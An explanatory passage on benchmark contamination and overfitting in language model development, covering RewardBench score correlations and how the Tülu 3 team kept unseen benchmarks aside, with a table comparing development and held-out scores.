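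Malik and colleagues also found a possible sign that developers had tuned reward models to the original RewardBench. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for their own. Contaminated preference data could cause this, but so could repeatedly choosing whichever model scored best on the original benchmark. Leading models also scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but this is weak evidence of contamination, because random guessing scores about 25 per cent on most of the new benchmark and 50 per cent on the old one.

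### Keeping some benchmarks unseen during development

A team can overfit to a benchmark without training on any of its questions, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Lambert and colleagues therefore used one set of benchmarks to develop Tülu 3 and did not look at scores on another set until they had finished. They also discarded every training dataset that was contaminated with the unseen set. The table compares the 8B model after supervised fine-tuning with the final version.

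| Skill | Development benchmark | SFT | Final | Unseen benchmark | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | 67.9 | 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Maths | MATH | 31.5 | 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 72.8 | 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 24.3 |
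| **Average** | | **64.9** | **68.8** | | **29.9** | **32.4** |

The unseen benchmarks are mostly harder, so lower scores on them don't by themselves indicate overfitting. The change between the two versions is more informative, and it shows that most of the improvement carried over. The later training stages raised the average by 3.9 points on the development benchmarks and 2.5 on the unseen ones. Maths gains carried over poorly, with a rise of 12.2 points on MATH but only 3.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. The researchers think this is mainly because the model had learned to write its answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires, and kept doing so where it interfered with the reasoning and the scoring.

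The clearest overfitting was in following precise instructions. IFEval uses 25 types of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 30,000 training prompts with the same types, then built IFEval-OOD from 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Removing all their synthetic prompts for instructions, maths and coding from supervised fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, but the IFEval-OOD score rose slightly, from 17.6 to 18.0. The model had learned IFEval's constraints from the synthetic prompts without getting better at new ones. A search for copied questions would not reveal this, because the training prompts could use the test's constraints in different wording.

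The researchers tested Tülu 3's safety only on benchmarks they also used during development, so the scores cannot show whether the model would refuse new kinds of harmful request equally well.
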